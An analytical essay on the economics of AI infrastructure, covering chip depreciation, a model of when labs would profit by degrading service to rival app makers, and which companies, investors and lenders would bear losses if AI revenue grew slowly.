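*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that cloud companies win by signing up customers before reporting the full cost of their AI chips. It says the chips are useful for only one to three years, while the companies spread the cost over five or six. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years reports an expense of $5 billion a year. Over three years, the expense would be $10 billion a year. The difference makes the business look more profitable at first, so the company can raise money easily and charge low prices. By the time it has to replace the chips, its customers have built their operations around its models and are reluctant to leave.

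The paper considers this outcome the most likely, but only if models stop improving much and switching is expensive. Models have kept improving since it was published, and customers on OpenRouter switch within weeks. Banks and other large companies take longer, so switching may still be expensive for part of the market. The paper considers it increasingly implausible that extra computing power will keep producing better models and a lasting advantage. Given the training runs and record scores of 2026, that possibility deserves more weight than the paper gave it.

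The paper also disagrees with Matsuoka about old chips. It estimates that generating text costs about five times as much on a three-year-old H100 as on a newer Nvidia chip, whereas Matsuoka finds that the H100 is cheaper once its owner has paid for it. Both can be right about efficiency, because only someone buying chips has to consider the purchase price. But their claims about how long chips last conflict. If heavy use destroys a chip within three years, as an anonymous Google engineer quoted in the paper says, few chips will last long enough to become the cheap, paid-off ones that Matsuoka's forecast depends on. Google, however, tells investors to expect chips to last six years.

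The last projection concerns companies that build apps on a lab's model and compete with the lab's own apps. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when the lab would profit by giving those companies slower or less reliable service. Its own app gains users, but it loses access fees if the other companies leave. Worse service pays if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q.

On the left, α is how much of an app's quality depends on the model, m is the lab's profit per user of its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival app's share. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival app maker stays, η is how readily app makers leave when service gets worse, and q is the quality of that service.

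If α is 0.6, m is 1.5, S is 0.3 and s is 0.1, the left side is about 0.22. With a fee of 0.2, ρ and q both at 0.8, and η at 0.5, the right side is 0.10. Worse service is profitable in this case because the left side is larger. If app makers are three times as ready to leave, the right side rises to 0.30 and worse service is no longer profitable.

Besanson thinks Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to behave this way, and that Anthropic has them mainly in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on Claude. But Besanson's model includes only one lab, and many app makers can easily change supplier. A lab could put more pressure on them by keeping its strongest model for itself and a few partners, because other suppliers might not have an equivalent. Labs also restrict models for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and outsiders may find it hard to tell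 the two motives apart. A lab that stopped training would lose its power over app makers as soon as they could get a better model elsewhere.

### Who would lose if revenue grew more slowly

Matsuoka estimates that the data centres companies have announced can pay for themselves only if the use of AI roughly doubles every year for four years and prices for the best models hold up. If the efficiency of serving models improves more slowly than he expects, growth of about 60 percent a year would be enough, because each token would take more chip time. OpenRouter's traffic has grown far faster, about 35-fold a year. But data-centre owners need revenue to pay their debts, and October figures from the payments company Ramp implied that businesses' spending on AI was growing by only 22 percent a year.

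The labs would feel a shortfall first, because they have promised to pay for computing whether or not their customers need it. Their shareholders would bear the loss until the money ran out, and then the cloud companies would be left with chips that nobody was paying for. The cloud companies could absorb much of this, since they earn large profits from other businesses and could use some of the chips themselves. However, their own AI products may not earn enough yet. Meta expects its Muse assistant to become profitable only after the cost of running it falls more than tenfold.

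Shareholders of the cloud companies can lose money even without a crisis. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in one day in October, erasing $500 billion of market value, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were reacting partly to slower growth in its search business, as well as to its spending on AI.

Chip makers would lose orders, and they have also taken on some of their customers' risk. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's report for the business outlet Yicai, chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans, and sometimes invest in those companies. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a data-centre campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion. It pays out only if a tenant goes bankrupt or fails to pay, and the amount declines over 20 years. Nvidia would therefore have to pay when its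 sales were probably falling too.

Shareholders take losses before lenders do, but some lenders have little protection. Developers can borrow to build data centres because big technology companies have signed leases for them. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskiest parts of that debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity suppliers, although much of that is to companies that could survive a slump in AI. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that when investors become nervous, "it is hard to know where risk resides". In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 market participants, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring.

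The losses would also depend on when each company bought its chips. If frontier prices hold, Matsuoka expects companies that bought in 2026 to do worst, because they paid the most for memory. They would break even only if about 31 percent of their tokens earned premium prices, well above the 10 to 20 percent he considers plausible. If competition from cheap models lowers frontier prices and the memory shortage continues, buyers in 2028 and 2029 would struggle instead, needing 21 to 38 percent. Buyers in 2027 would need only 8 to 11 percent in either case.

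A joint stop in training would hurt the industry more than slow growth would, because demand for training chips would disappear everywhere at once. Newcomers might benefit, as they did after the telecommunications crash of 2001, when they could buy fibre-optic networks cheaply and use them for decades. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that AI chips become useless too soon for this to happen again. If Matsuoka is right that old chips can stay in profitable use for years, a newcomer that bought them from a bankrupt owner could compete with the largest companies.
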